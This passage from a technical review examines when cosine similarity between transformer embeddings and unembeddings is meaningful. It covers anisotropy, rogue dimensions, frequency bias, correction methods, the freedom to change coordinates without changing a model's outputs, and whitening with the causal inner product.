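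Here $r_s$ reflects how often $s$ occurs, $P(t' \mid s)$ is the probability that $t'$ comes next, and $u_{t'}$ is the unembedding of $t'$. Training moves each embedding towards a weighted average of the unembeddings of the tokens that follow it. If the same tokens follow "Monday" and "Tuesday" in the same proportions, their embeddings move in the same direction. The remaining terms include the model's predictions, which offset this movement as they improve, so the formula describes how embeddings move early in training better than where they end up. It also leaves out attention.

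Yao and Xu tested this idea by training small networks on sums. Each input had a starting number and two addition tokens, each of which meant adding a certain amount from 11 to 20. In one version, the addition tokens led to different answers but occurred with the same starting numbers. Their embeddings quickly lined up in numerical order. In another version, the answers had the same distribution for every addition token, and only the starting numbers differed. The order still appeared, but more slowly, as the theory predicts. When neither distribution distinguished the tokens, a linear network's embeddings eventually all pointed in nearly the same direction.

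The evidence from language is looser. Yao and Xu trained models with the Qwen2.5 architecture on parts of the Pile, a large public text collection, and compared the cosine of two tokens' embeddings with the cosine of their next-token distributions. The two matched best for the most similar pairs, those in the tail. In the released Qwen2.5-3B, counts from the Pile also reproduced the numerical order of the digits 0 to 9. Yao and Xu warn that this may not generalise to other released models, because the result depends on a model's starting values and actual training data.

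Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, approached the question from the other end and asked what an accurate model's vectors must look like. The proof concerns the vectors that score candidate tokens, which are the unembeddings unless the model is tied. It compares them with the contexts in which tokens occur, using the Hellinger distance. For tokens $v$ and $w$ with context distributions $P(X \mid v)$ and $P(X \mid w)$, this distance is

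$$H(v,w) = \sqrt{1 - \sum_X \sqrt{P(X \mid v)\,P(X \mid w)}}$$

It is 0 if the two tokens occur in identical contexts with identical frequencies, and 1 if they never share a context. Wang's theorem bounds it from both sides:

$$\sqrt{1 - e^{-b^2 D/8}} - \sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{p_{\min}}} \;\le\; H(v,w) \;\le\; \sqrt{1 - e^{-B^2 D/8}} + \sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{p_{\min}}}$$

$D$ is the squared Euclidean distance between the two unembeddings, $b$ and $B$ are constants of the model, $\epsilon$ is its average prediction error, and $p_{\min}$ is the frequency of the rarer token. If the model is perfect, the error terms are zero, and two tokens have the same vector exactly when they occur in the same contexts.

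Wang notes that the result is unreliable for rare tokens. A Hellinger distance always lies between 0 and 1, so the bounds rule out no possible distance once $\epsilon$ is as large as $p_{\min}$. For a token that makes up one in 10,000 of the text, $\epsilon$ would have to be below 0.0001 for the bounds to be informative. At most 10,000 tokens can be that common, so more than 90% of Llama 3's vocabulary is rarer. In Wang's simulation with 16 artificial word groups, the distances between the groups' embeddings had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the differences between their contexts. The relationship can therefore hold well in practice, but the theorem guarantees it only for common tokens.

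Yao and Xu's formula also implies that a token's input embedding depends on the tokens that come after it, while its unembedding depends on those that come before. Guha found that these two vectors are largely at right angles in untied models, so a test on one matrix is weak evidence about the other.

On this account, cosine similarity groups tokens by how people use them, which overlaps with meaning but isn't identical to it. "Hot" and "cold" occur in many of the same contexts, so they should have similar vectors despite being opposites.

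### How one coordinate can dominate

In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019), Kawin Ethayarajh reported that randomly chosen words have a high cosine similarity in later transformer layers. In the last layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, any two words had a cosine similarity close to 1. Random words in later layers were also nearly as similar as two uses of the same word. Ethayarajh used the term "anisotropy" for this high average similarity. One natural interpretation was that all the vectors lie in a narrow cone.

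Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found a much more local cause. They began by splitting cosine similarity into one contribution per coordinate:

$$\cos(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{d} c_k(x,y), \qquad c_k(x,y) = \frac{x_k\, y_k}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

The average of $c_k$ over many random pairs is coordinate $k$'s contribution to anisotropy. If a model's 768 coordinates contributed equally, each would supply 0.13% of the total. Timkey and van Schijndel computed the actual shares from 500,000 pairs of Wikipedia tokens in four models from 2018 and 2019: BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, a single coordinate supplied 99% or more of the average cosine. In XLNet's last layer, the largest coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others averaged −0.08. In the fixed word vectors of Word2Vec and GloVe, no coordinate's share exceeded about 11%.

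A coordinate that contributes a large share of the cosine ruins the measure when it also varies a lot between tokens, because it then determines which pairs count as similar. If its value is nearly the same for every token, it raises all the cosines together and leaves the differences between them to the other coordinates. To tell these cases apart, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the coordinates with the largest contributions, recomputed all the cosines and correlated them with the originals. The squared correlation, $r^2$, is the share of the variation in the original cosines that the remaining coordinates can account for.

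| Model and layer | Average cosine of random pairs | Share from largest coordinate | $r^2$ without it | $r^2$ without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.124 | 0.150 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97% | 0.028 | 0.024 |

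In GPT-2's last layer, the largest coordinate supplies three quarters of the average cosine, but deleting it leaves $r^2$ at 0.82. It acts mostly as a constant offset, and the harmful variation is in the next-largest coordinates. The problem is worse in BERT's layer 11, although its lower average cosine would make BERT look like the safer model. When one coordinate is deleted there, the other 767 account for under 5% of the variation, so ranking word pairs by cosine in that layer means ranking them almost entirely by a single number. In most of the models' earliest layers, deleting coordinates changed very little.

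The published results for deleting three coordinates and for deleting five are identical to three decimals in every layer of all four transformers, so one set is probably a copy of the other. Timkey and van Schijndel also repeated the analysis with Euclidean distance, but their results for RoBERTa and XLNet match the cosine results in every layer, which looks like another copying error. The Euclidean results for GPT-2 do differ from the cosine results, but deleting the three coordinates with the highest variance leaves $r^2$ below 0.04 in layers 7 to 10, so switching from cosine to Euclidean distance does not solve the problem.

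Rogue dimensions affect the model's output far less than they affect cosine similarity. If the model relied on them as heavily as cosine does, cosine might still be a fair picture of the model. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by setting one coordinate at a time to zero in each of the last four layers and measuring how far the model's predicted probabilities moved, averaged over 10,000 predictions. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominate cosine had almost no effect. In BERT, the gap between a coordinate's influence on cosine and its influence on the output was smaller. Zeroing a rogue dimension also often changed the predictions more than zeroing an ordinary one did, so these dimensions do contribute to the output.

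They seem to carry mundane information. Their values distinguish full stops and the first token of the input from other tokens. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of first-position tokens had an average cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. A test that puts some words at the start of the input and others after a prefix could therefore separate them by position alone. Excluding first-position tokens is an easy precaution.

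Direct evidence of this kind is much thinner for current models. One warning sign comes from Gemma 7B, where Guha's line for the input embeddings is at 0.999, which is only possible if many pairs of tokens have very high cosines. Guha did not investigate the cause, which could be one oversized coordinate or an offset spread over hundreds of coordinates. The split by coordinate would distinguish the two, and it needs only a sample of ordinary text. Researchers have to repeat this check for each model and layer they use, because rogue dimensions differ between models and sometimes between layers.

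### Where anisotropy comes from

According to an early explanation, rare tokens cause the whole set of vectors to drift in a shared direction over time. Whenever a model trains on a piece of text, it lowers the scores of the tokens that did not come next. A rare token is almost always among them, so its vector keeps moving the same way.

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested whether rare tokens cause anisotropy by looking at models that have none. Several language models that read and predict single characters or bytes were at least as anisotropic as the token-based ones, and all the layers of the three speech models they tested had an average cosine of at least 0.2. So rare tokens can't be the only cause. Most of the image models that use convolutions instead of attention had average cosines near zero, which makes attention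 a possible cause. But two image transformers, MiT and ViT, also had low values, so "inherent" in the title is too strong.

The proposed mechanism starts from the fact that useful attention is often sharp, with most of the weight on a few tokens. Godey and colleagues added a shared vector to the inputs of an untrained transformer block and found that attention became sharper as they made the vector larger, although small vectors had little effect. They also found that as a BERT model trained, the average query and the average key in a head drifted along the same line, in the same or opposite directions, while attention sharpened.

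Part of this argument is incomplete. If $\bar{k}$ is the average key, a head's score for position $j$ splits into

$$q_i \cdot k_j = q_i \cdot \bar{k} + q_i \cdot (k_j - \bar{k})$$

The first term is the same for every $j$, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output, so aligned averages make the scores bigger without sharpening attention. A large shared part in the queries can still sharpen attention through the second term by magnifying the differences between keys. So the drift may well be useful to the model, but the alignment that Godey and colleagues highlight would not be the reason.

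In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) look for the cause of anisotropy in the training process instead. The update to a weight matrix is larger along directions in which its input vectors vary more. Those directions then have more influence on later layers, which makes further updates along them larger too. The researchers tested ten small models, including versions of Pythia, SmolLM2 and EuroBERT. For each, they found the main directions of variation early in training and measured the ratio of update size along these directions to update size along an equal number of directions at right angles to them. The ratio generally fell during training, from 20.6 to 1.6 in the last layer of EuroBERT-610m, for example, though it rose at several layers of the French model moderncamembert-base. Bernas and colleagues take this general decline to mean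 that anisotropy forms early and then persists.

Updates could pass this test even without the feedback loop. Each update is a product of the input vector and an error signal, so it will usually be larger where the inputs vary more. Bernas and colleagues also measure how unevenly the updates spread over all directions, which is a different quantity from the average cosine of token vectors. Their account is plausible, but showing that the feedback loop causes high cosines would require changing the training process and checking whether the high cosines disappear.

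### Frequent words

Cosine similarity is also biased by word frequency. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) used about 5,400 pairs of sentences that share a word, either with the same meaning or with different meanings (as in "carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water"). They averaged BERT's last four layers to get a vector for each use of the word, and counted a pair as having the same meaning if the cosine exceeded 0.8, the threshold that worked best on training data. For the most frequent tenth of the words, experts had labelled 54% of pairs as having the same meaning, compared with 25% under the cosine threshold.

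Frequent words tend to have more senses, which could explain their lower cosines without any bias. So Zhou and colleagues analysed the "same meaning" and "different meaning" pairs separately and controlled for each word's number of dictionary senses. More frequent words still had lower cosines. They also found the effect between different words in a second dataset, where people had rated similarity from 1 to 10.

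One likely reason is that a frequent word's vectors cover a larger region. For each of 39,621 words, Zhou and colleagues computed the smallest ball containing the word's vectors from ten different sentences. The ball's radius correlated at 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. If a word's vectors are widely scattered, more of them will fall outside any fixed angle around a related word's vector. The formal version of this argument covers only two dimensions and assumes that the ball grows in a particular way, so it is more an illustration than a proof.

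Adding a correction for frequency barely helps. Cosine alone explained 44.3% of the variation in human ratings, and cosine with frequency explained 44.6%. Zhou and colleagues did not try the corrections for rogue dimensions, so we don't know how much of the bias those would remove. We also don't know how large the bias is in models other than BERT. Matching the frequencies of related and unrelated pairs is still safer.

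### Four corrections

Centring subtracts the average token vector $\mu$ from each vector, giving $x' = x - \mu$. In the four-word example, $\mu$ is $(10, 0, 0)$, so centring has the same effect as dropping coordinate 1 did earlier. The cosine similarity of robin is then 0 with sparrows and chair, and −1 with stools. Centring removes the common offset but doesn't separate the categories any better.

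Standardisation also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation $\sigma_k$:

$$z_k = \frac{x_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

This gives every coordinate the same variance. It amounts to centring followed by the inner product $M = \text{diag}(1/\sigma_1^2, \ldots, 1/\sigma_d^2)$. (Whitening, which the next section covers, also removes the correlations between coordinates.)

A third method removes the top principal components, which are the perpendicular directions along which the centred vectors vary most. If the columns of $V$ are the top $D$ components, the corrected vector is

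$$x' = (I - VV^\top)(x - \mu)$$

Timkey and van Schijndel took this method from earlier work on fixed word vectors, which recommended setting $D$ to about $d/100$, or 7 for a model with 768 coordinates.

The last option, rank correlation, needs no average vector. It replaces each coordinate with its rank among the coordinates of the same vector, then correlates the two lists of ranks. A rogue dimension still tends to take the top or bottom rank, but it can no longer dominate the result. In vectors with $d$ coordinates, any one coordinate can contribute at most $3(d-1)/(d(d+1))$ to the correlation, or about 0.4% when $d = 768$.

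The four-word example needs a small change to show how the first three methods differ. Suppose coordinate 1 is 16 for robin and stools and 4 for sparrows and chair, perhaps because it reflects each word's position in its sentence. Its mean is still 10, but its standard deviation is now 6.

| Robin compared with | sparrows | chair | stools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Centred | −0.95 | −0.95 | 0.89 |
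| Standardised | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Centred, top component removed | 0 | 0 | −1 |

In the raw vectors, robin is closest to stools, the one word with which it shares neither category nor number. After centring, robin is still closest to stools, and this false result looks far more convincing. Standardisation corrects it, though coordinate 1 still counts as much as the other two. Removing the top component deletes coordinate 1. None of the methods puts robin nearer to sparrows than to chair, because nothing in the means and variances indicates that category matters more than grammatical number.

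Timkey and van Schijndel compared all four methods on human similarity ratings for 4,577 word pairs. Standardisation was the most reliable and improved the match with human ratings in every layer except BERT's early ones. Rank correlation helped in every layer of every model, but often by less than standardisation. Centring helped substantially in most models but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates have extremely high variance, as in the altered example.

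Removing seven components generally worked, but not in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. In RoBERTa, removing only one gave better results. In GPT-2's last layer, no number made a significant difference. Researchers must therefore choose how many components to remove for each model, which gives them one more chance to pick a flattering result.

With the corrections, the last layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle ones, or better. Earlier studies had concluded that transformers lose word meaning near the output, but at least part of that apparent loss came from how similarity was measured. Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 sentences, which removes most of the effect of context, so the corrections may help less with single token vectors. A natural next test would be whether standardisation raises the low typicality scores in the previous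 section.

The sample used to compute $\mu$ also matters. If a researcher centres robin and sparrows on their own average, $(10, 1, 0)$ in the original example, they become $(0, 0, 1)$ and $(0, 0, -1)$, with a cosine of −1, because subtracting the average removes everything the two bird words share. Centring a small test set on its own average also pushes the average cosine below zero. The centred vectors add up to zero, so if $n$ of them have equal lengths, their average pairwise cosine is exactly $-1/(n-1)$, which is −1/3 for the four words. Computing $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from a large sample of ordinary text at the same layer avoids both problems.

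### Whether anisotropy is a defect

Several researchers now doubt that anisotropy is bad in itself. Bernas and colleagues cite work from 2024 showing that a fully isotropic space, with vectors spread evenly in all directions, can conflict with clustering or with separating classes linearly. They also cite an experiment in which preserving or increasing anisotropy during training often improved performance. Tokens that form tight groups can't also be spread evenly, and a test for groups is meant to detect that unevenness.

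A high average cosine may do little harm to similarity measurements. In the original four-word example, centring changed the scores but not their order, so the AUC would stay the same. However, fixed thresholds would fail, and so would comparisons of raw cosines between layers or models.

It is more dangerous to make the reverse mistake and trust a similarity ranking because the average cosine is near zero, since the ranking can still be useless. Godey and colleagues report a 2021 result that subtracting the average vector makes a language model's vectors almost perfectly isotropic. But after this centring, one to three coordinates still dominated the cosine in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. Running Timkey and van Schijndel's $r^2$ test both before and after centring is a better check because it measures whether a few coordinates still determine which pairs look similar.

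Corrections can also remove the information the researcher is looking for. If coordinate 2 in the original example, which separates animals from furniture, were twice as large, it would be the top principal component of the centred vectors. Deleting it would leave robin identical to chair and opposite to sparrows. A large direction might hold punctuation, position or the category under test, and a researcher can't tell which from its size alone.

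## Choosing an inner product that the model justifies

The corrections in the previous section adjust directions according to how much the vectors vary along them, but this variation doesn't show whether the model uses those directions. An inner product based on how the model's weights act on the vectors would be better justified. But the weights don't determine a unique inner product, because the same model can have many versions with different vectors and identical outputs.

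After centring, the four words of the running example are robin $(0, 1, 1)$, sparrows $(0, 1, -1)$, chair $(0, -1, 1)$ and stools $(0, -1, -1)$. Suppose a later layer scores them with the weights $(0, 6, 1)$, so robin scores $6 + 1 = 7$. If we triple coordinate 2 in every vector and divide its weight by 3, robin becomes $(0, 3, 1)$, the weights become $(0, 2, 1)$, and robin still scores 7. The other words' scores don't change either. But the cosine between robin and sparrows rises from 0 to $(9 - 1)/10 = 0.8$, and the cosine between robin and chair falls from 0 to −0.8. If we had tripled coordinate 3 instead, the cosine between robin and chair would have been 0.8.

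In general, if $D$ is an invertible matrix and $W$ is the matrix that reads the vectors, then

$$x' = Dx, \quad W' = WD^{-1} \quad \Rightarrow \quad W'x' = Wx$$

When a linear map $D$ transforms the vectors, their new dot product equals the inner product of the original vectors with $M = D^\top D$. Any invertible $M$ of this form is therefore the ordinary dot product in some equally good version of the model. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (2019) made this point about fixed word vectors. Cosine stays the same only under rotations, reflections and overall scaling, while the training objective stays the same under many other transformations as well.

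Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, took two small image classifiers, neither of them a transformer, multiplied the vectors by an invertible matrix just before the final linear layer, and undid the change in that layer. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine between two images' vectors changed by 0.13 on average in a network for handwritten digits and by 0.05 in a network for photographs. In both, the ten nearest neighbours before and after had a Jaccard overlap (shared neighbours divided by all neighbours on either list) of 0.72. Cain takes this to mean that 28% of neighbours changed, but two lists of ten with that overlap share about 8.4 items, so the figure is closer to 16%. A more extreme matrix would have changed the cosines and neighbours more.

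This freedom also has a limit. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem about models that end in a softmax. If two such models give identical probabilities for every input, and their vectors span all the available dimensions, then an invertible linear map turns one model's last-layer vectors into the other's. So if a linear function separates French contexts from Spanish ones in the first model, one will do so in the second, but the angles between vectors need not match. The theorem also requires the probabilities to match exactly. Two models can be extremely close by KL divergence, the usual measure of the gap between predictions, and still have vectors that no linear map aligns.

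### Whether training can fix the scale

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed how much cosine similarity can depend on a detail of training. They studied matrix factorisation, a method used in recommender systems. A table $X$ records which users chose which items, and training fits matrices $A$ and $B$ so that $XAB^\top$ approximates $X$. Each row of $B$ is the vector for one item. Multiplying a column of $A$ by a nonzero number and dividing the same column of $B$ by that number leaves $AB^\top$ unchanged, so every prediction stays the same.

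Training usually adds a penalty on large weights. If the penalty applies to the product $AB^\top$, such rescalings don't change it, so the cosines between items are arbitrary. When the vectors have as many coordinates as there are items, one such rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero. If the penalty instead applies to $XA$ and $B$ separately, which resembles the weight decay common in deep learning, the solution can vary only by rotation, so the cosines are unique.

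Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five clusters, and trained item vectors with 50 coordinates. Different permitted rescalings made the clusters look very different. The second penalty gives a unique solution, but that doesn't guarantee that the cosines are meaningful, and the researchers had no way to decide whether this solution gives the best similarities.

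Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replied that the training objective causes the problem. If training keeps every item vector at length 1, the optimiser can't rescale the coordinates, because that would change the lengths. Normalising the vectors only after training doesn't solve the problem, because the arbitrary scaling has already affected their directions. Several widely used models normalise during training, including CLIP, which matches images with text.

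But Bouhsine's proof has a gap. It assumes that stretching one coordinate and shrinking another can't cancel out in the vectors' lengths, but they can in the four-word example. When the centred vectors are scaled to length 1, robin is $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ on coordinates 2 and 3. Multiplying coordinate 2 by $\sqrt{1.5}$ and coordinate 3 by $\sqrt{0.5}$ keeps every squared length at $(1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1$, but raises the cosine between robin and sparrows from 0 to $(1.5 - 0.5)/2 = 0.5$.

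A large and varied set of vectors rules out this kind of rescaling, since every vector adds a condition. Changes that mix coordinates are harder to exclude. With 4,096 coordinates, $M$ has about 8.4 million free entries, while keeping all of Llama 3's 128,256 unembeddings at length 1 would impose only 128,256 conditions. So even if a language model were trained with normalised unembeddings, the length requirement alone would not determine the cosines between them.

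### What a transformer fixes

Each transformer block normalises the token vector before reading it, which limits the changes of coordinates that the weights can compensate for. In models that skip the subtraction of the mean, normalising divides the vector by a number proportional to its ordinary length. If a change of coordinates lengthens some token vectors more than others, no fixed set of weights can undo it. The weights can still compensate for rotations, but rotations don't affect cosines.

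The second constraint is that all layers share one residual stream. A change of coordinates has to apply to the input embeddings and to everything the layers add, so it can't rescale the residual stream at layer 10 alone.

These constraints are weak when a large shared component dominates the vectors' lengths. Stretching the smaller coordinates then hardly affects normalisation, and a model with slightly different weights could produce nearly the same outputs. In the original example, coordinate 1 is 10 for every word, and all four squared lengths are 102. Tripling coordinate 2 raises all four to 110, so normalisation shrinks every vector by the same extra factor, which later weights can undo exactly.

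Some weights can be rescaled or transformed in two places without changing the model's output. Inside an attention head, multiplying $W_V$ by an invertible matrix and $W_O$ by its inverse leaves the product $W_{OV}$ unchanged, so cosines between value vectors are arbitrary. Just before the output, the last normalisation step multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. Tripling one of these weights and dividing that coordinate of every unembedding by 3 changes no prediction, provided the model doesn't share its unembeddings with its input embeddings. Steck and colleagues described this rescaling. Multiplying the learned weights into the unembeddings before comparing them removes its effect.

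### Shifting all the unembeddings

Unembeddings can also all move together. Nielsen (2026), in *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations*, proved that this makes the cosine between any two of them arbitrary. Add the same vector $c$ to every unembedding $u_t$. Each token's score rises by $c \cdot x$, which is the same for all tokens, so it cancels in the softmax:

$$\frac{e^{(u_t + c)\cdot x}}{\sum_s e^{(u_s + c)\cdot x}} = \frac{e^{c \cdot x}\, e^{u_t \cdot x}}{e^{c \cdot x} \sum_s e^{u_s \cdot x}} = \frac{e^{u_t \cdot x}}{\sum_s e^{u_s \cdot x}}$$

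If two tokens have different unembeddings $u$ and $v$, choosing $c = -(u+v)/2$ turns them into $(u-v)/2$ and $-(u-v)/2$, which point in opposite directions, so their cosine is −1. Choosing $c = u - 2v$ turns them into $2(u-v)$ and $u-v$, which point the same way, so their cosine is 1. For example, $(1, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 1)$ have a cosine of 0.8. Adding $(-0.75, -0.75)$ to both makes it −1, and adding $(0, -1.5)$ makes it 1. The model's predictions are the same in all three cases.

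The shift $c$ in a trained model can be an accident of the optimiser. For a single prediction, the gradient for token $t$'s unembedding is $(p_t - y_t)\,x$, where $p_t$ is the predicted probability and $y_t$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Both $p$ and $y$ add up to 1, so the gradients for all tokens add up to zero, and plain gradient descent would leave the average unembedding unchanged. Optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size separately for each weight, can change it. In an untied model, the average unembedding has no effect on the probabilities, which is a strong argument for centring.

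Centring removes the shift, but Nielsen shows that high cosines still don't guarantee that a model favours two tokens in the same contexts. One example has five centred unembeddings in two dimensions: $(1.4, -1)$, $(1.4, 1)$, $(-0.9, 0.3)$, $(-1, 0)$ and $(-0.9, -0.3)$. The third and fifth have a cosine of 0.8, but they can never tie for the highest probability because they only get equal scores on the horizontal axis, where another token always scores higher. The second and third can tie, although their cosine is about −0.6. The same problem occurs in another example where every unembedding has length 1. Because these examples are constructed, they don't show how often cosine is misleading in a real vocabulary. They also don't contradict Wang's theorem from the previous section, which uses distances between unembeddings, because a shift leaves those distances unchanged.

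*What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us* (Nielsen and Grivas, 2026) identifies which cosines constrain a model's predictions. A softmax model ranks token $s$ above token $t$ when $(u_s - u_t) \cdot x$ is positive, so the ranking depends on the differences between unembeddings. The cosines between all these differences determine which rankings the model can produce, but the cosines between the unembeddings themselves do not. A model that makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each label predicts label $t$ when $u_t \cdot x$ is positive, so in that case the cosines between the unembeddings do determine which combinations of labels are possible.

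This is impractical for a full vocabulary, since Llama 3's tokens have about 8.2 billion pairwise differences. The implication also holds in only one direction, because an invertible change of coordinates alters the cosines between differences but not the possible rankings. Comparing differences therefore removes the effect of shifting the vectors but not of stretching them.

### Whitening and the causal inner product

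Stretching stops mattering if $M$ changes along with the coordinates. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of a set of vectors, which records how much each coordinate varies and how each pair of coordinates varies together. Whitening multiplies the centred vectors by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, after which all coordinates have variance 1 and no two are correlated. The dot product of whitened vectors is the inner product with $M = \Sigma^{-1}$. If $D$ changes the coordinates, the covariance becomes $D\Sigma D^\top$, and

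$$(Dx)^\top (D \Sigma D^\top)^{-1} (Dy) = x^\top \Sigma^{-1} y$$

The changes cancel, so every version of the model gives the same answer. In the four-word example, tripling coordinate 2 also triples its standard deviation. Whitening divides by that standard deviation, which removes the factor of three, so the cosine between robin and sparrows is 0 in both versions. Standardisation would also have worked here, but it can't undo changes that mix coordinates. Whitening still leaves robin as close to chair as to sparrows, so a stable answer isn't necessarily the one the researcher wants.

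Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, looked for a reason why an inner product should also fit meaning. They start from concepts that can vary in isolation, such as a word's language or the gender it refers to. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. "King", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of English or French with male or female, so these two concepts are separable. English–French and English–Russian are not, because they can't vary independently. A causal inner product makes the directions of any two causally separable concepts orthogonal.

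The direction of a concept is the average difference between paired unembeddings, such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man". Finding $M$ from such directions alone would require thousands of them. Park and colleagues therefore also assume that learning that a word drawn at random from the vocabulary is French reveals almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman.

Let $a$ and $b$ be the directions of two separable concepts, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of the unembeddings over the vocabulary. Park and colleagues prove that, for a causal inner product, adding $Ma$ to the last-layer token vector changes the first concept and leaves the second alone. They assume that $(Ma)\cdot u_t$ and $(Mb)\cdot u_t$ are uncorrelated over all tokens $t$, which means

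$$a^\top M \Sigma M\, b = 0$$

Setting $M = \Sigma^{-1}$ turns this into $a^\top \Sigma^{-1} b = 0$, which is the orthogonality Park and colleagues wanted. Other matrices also satisfy the requirements, because $d$ numbers remain free in a space with $d$ coordinates. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing these numbers, and they use $\Sigma^{-1}$ because it is simple.

A small made-up example shows the effect. Suppose the unembeddings are king $(0,0)$, queen $(2,0)$, roi $(2,2)$ and reine $(4,2)$. The male–female direction is $(2,0)$ and the English–French direction is $(2,2)$, with an ordinary cosine of 0.71. The covariance matrix and its inverse are

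$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $(2,2)$ by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives $(0,2)$, whose dot product with $(2,0)$ is 0. The two concepts are now orthogonal.

### The experiments on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested their method on LLaMA-2 7B with 27 concepts: 22 word relations from a standard analogy test, four language pairs, and a contrast between common and rare synonyms. For each word pair, they computed the concept's direction from the other pairs and projected the difference between the pair's vectors onto it. For 26 of the 27 concepts, these differences lined up with the direction much better than those of 100,000 random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. Because they computed each direction without the pair being tested, the result is good evidence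 that many concepts have a direction their word pairs share.

Park and colleagues then computed the causal inner product between every pair of concept directions. Most directions were close to orthogonal, but verb concepts overlapped with each other, and so did language pairs. The capitalisation direction also overlapped with every language pair except French–Spanish. They suggest this exception may be because French and Spanish have similar capitalisation rules.

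In a third test, the French–Spanish direction separated passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia, and the male–female direction didn't. This result supports the French–Spanish direction but not the inner product, because the test uses only the ordinary dot product of an unembedding direction with a token vector, which is the same in every version of the model.

In the last test, adding a growing multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}a$, where $a$ is the male–female direction, made "queen" replace "king" as the most likely next word after "Long live the". In similar contexts, the same addition raised the odds of "queen" over "king" but hardly changed the odds of "King" over "king".

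At the last layer, this result follows arithmetically from the orthogonality, so it isn't independent confirmation. Adding $\alpha \Sigma^{-1} a$, where $a$ is the male–female direction, changes the log-odds of "King" over "king" by $\alpha\, a^\top \Sigma^{-1}(u_{\text{King}} - u_{\text{king}})$ in every context. This is $\alpha$ times the causal inner product between $a$ and the difference vector of one capitalisation pair. If the two are orthogonal, the change is zero and the steering has to be selective. The case for this inner product therefore depends mostly on whether the orthogonality itself is informative.

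The method also covers only part of what people mean by a concept. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that the method needs pairs of single tokens, which a concept like truthfulness doesn't have, and that one pair can represent several concepts. "King" and "queen", for instance, are also playing cards. Park and colleagues note that they don't address intermediate layers.

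### Orthogonality almost everywhere

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "animal". The extended theory predicts certain right angles between the directions of broad and narrow categories. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* tested how surprising these right angles are by running the same code on groups of words that shouldn't show them.

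One control used five random groups of about a hundred words, one of which included "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". Another used emotion words, and a third replaced the trained unembeddings with random ones. All three produced much the same near-orthogonality as the real categories. In the emotion control, words for joy were centred near zero along the direction for sadness, although the article predicted negative values. That prediction is debatable, since opposites often occur in similar contexts, but the results from the random groups and random unembeddings don't depend on it.

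Whitening itself explains much of this. Centring and whitening turn any three tokens in two dimensions into an equilateral triangle, unless they lie on a line, so "dog" ends up as far from "cat" as from "chair". Any $n$ tokens in general position likewise become equally far apart when the space has at least $n - 1$ dimensions, and any categories invented for them will then have the predicted right angles. Real vocabularies are much larger than the number of coordinates, so whitening can't make all the distances equal. But random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so chance alone would produce a value near zero.

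When a test set is small, the covariance used to whiten it has to come from a much larger sample, as with centring. Shani and colleagues use 1,049 items, and vectors in a 7-billion-parameter model typically have more coordinates than that. Whitening the items with their own covariance would generally give every pair a cosine of exactly −1/1048, which would erase all information about categories.

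A commenter on the article also noted that the words for mammals in the original figure helped to define the "animal" direction, so they would score highly on it by construction. The figure with random groups was built the same way, so it is unclear what either figure could have shown.

The controls undermine orthogonality as evidence, but the overlaps between concepts might still be informative. For some of them, we first need to rule out a simpler explanation, which is that the word lists share tokens. If whitening made all tokens exactly orthogonal and equally long, the directions "walks" minus "walk" and "walking" minus "walk" would still have a cosine of 0.5, because both subtract "walk". Shared tokens can therefore produce blocks of overlapping verb or language concepts without any similarity in meaning. The overlap between capitalisation and language pairs is more interesting because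 those lists are less likely to share words.

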